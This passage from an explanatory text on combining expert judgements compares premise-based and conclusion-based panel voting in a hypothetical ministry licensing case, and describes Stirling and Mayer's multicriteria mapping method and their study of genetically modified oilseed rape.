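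The better procedure for reaching the truth depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose each expert has an independent 70% chance of being right about each premise. If the risk is severe and the regulator is competent, the panel correctly approves the licence 61% of the time when it votes on the premises and 49% when it votes on the conclusion. If only one premise is true, it correctly rejects the licence 83% of the time when it votes on the premises and 89% when it votes on the conclusion. A ministry therefore has a reason to have the panel vote on the premises if it most fears rejecting a needed licence, and on the conclusion if it most fears approving a useless one. It should choose the procedure before it sees the votes, so that it can't pick whichever one gives the answer it wants.

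It may not need either. Expert 2 objects only to the regulator, so the ministry could ask him what the regulator would need for him to consider it competent. If he says it needs twenty more engineers and the ministry hires them, the licence has a majority under both procedures.

### Keeping the rankings apart

*Multicriteria mapping* starts from the view that an analyst shouldn't merge the experts' rankings. Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex and Sue Mayer of GeneWatch UK, which scrutinised genetic technology, developed it in the late 1990s during the British dispute over genetically modified crops.

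A researcher interviews each participant separately, usually for two or three hours. The participant considers a common set of options, may add others, and then names her own criteria. She can also veto an option on principle. She gives every option two scores on each criterion, one under optimistic assumptions and one under pessimistic ones, and explains the difference. Finally, she weights the criteria, sees the resulting ranking on a screen, and can revise her answers. The method calculates totals with the additive rule, but gives each option a range instead of a single figure.

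For Expert 1, embedded evaluators might score 100 on finding danger if the company cooperates and 60 if it steers them away from trouble, so their total would range from 51 to 71. If good recruitment could raise the score of the company's own testers from 60 to 80, their total would range from 50 to 60. The ranges overlap, so her first choice depends partly on how she expects the company to behave, which her single total of 71 didn't show.

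Stirling and Mayer tested the method with 12 people from industry, science, government advisory bodies and public interest groups. They compared six ways of growing oilseed rape. Three used genetically modified seed under different controls, and the others were organic farming, a reduced-pesticide system and ordinary intensive farming, all without modified seed. The participants used very different criteria, and those from industry tended to rate the modified crop more favourably. Even so, organic farming did well from most points of view, and modified seed with only voluntary controls generally did badly. With only 12 participants, chosen for their range of views, the study couldn't show how common each view was, but it could identify options that did well or badly among people who agreed on little else.

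The ministry could use its own three experts in the same way. If embedded evaluators could report after 4 weeks instead of 12, their totals on the original scale would rise to 87 for Expert 1, 76 for Expert 2 and 85 for Expert 3. They would come first for Experts 1 and 3 and 2 points behind the audit for Expert 2, and the majority cycle would disappear.

If no faster version is available, the map leaves the ministry with three designs, each ranked first by at least one expert. Adding optimistic and pessimistic scores usually widens the overlaps. Interviewing a dozen people also takes days of work. Because they all name different criteria, the researcher has to group the criteria before comparing the results, and so makes some of the judgements that the method was meant to leave to participants. The method is of little use to a minister who wants one answer quickly, and a less scrupulous minister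 could quote whichever expert's ranking he preferred.
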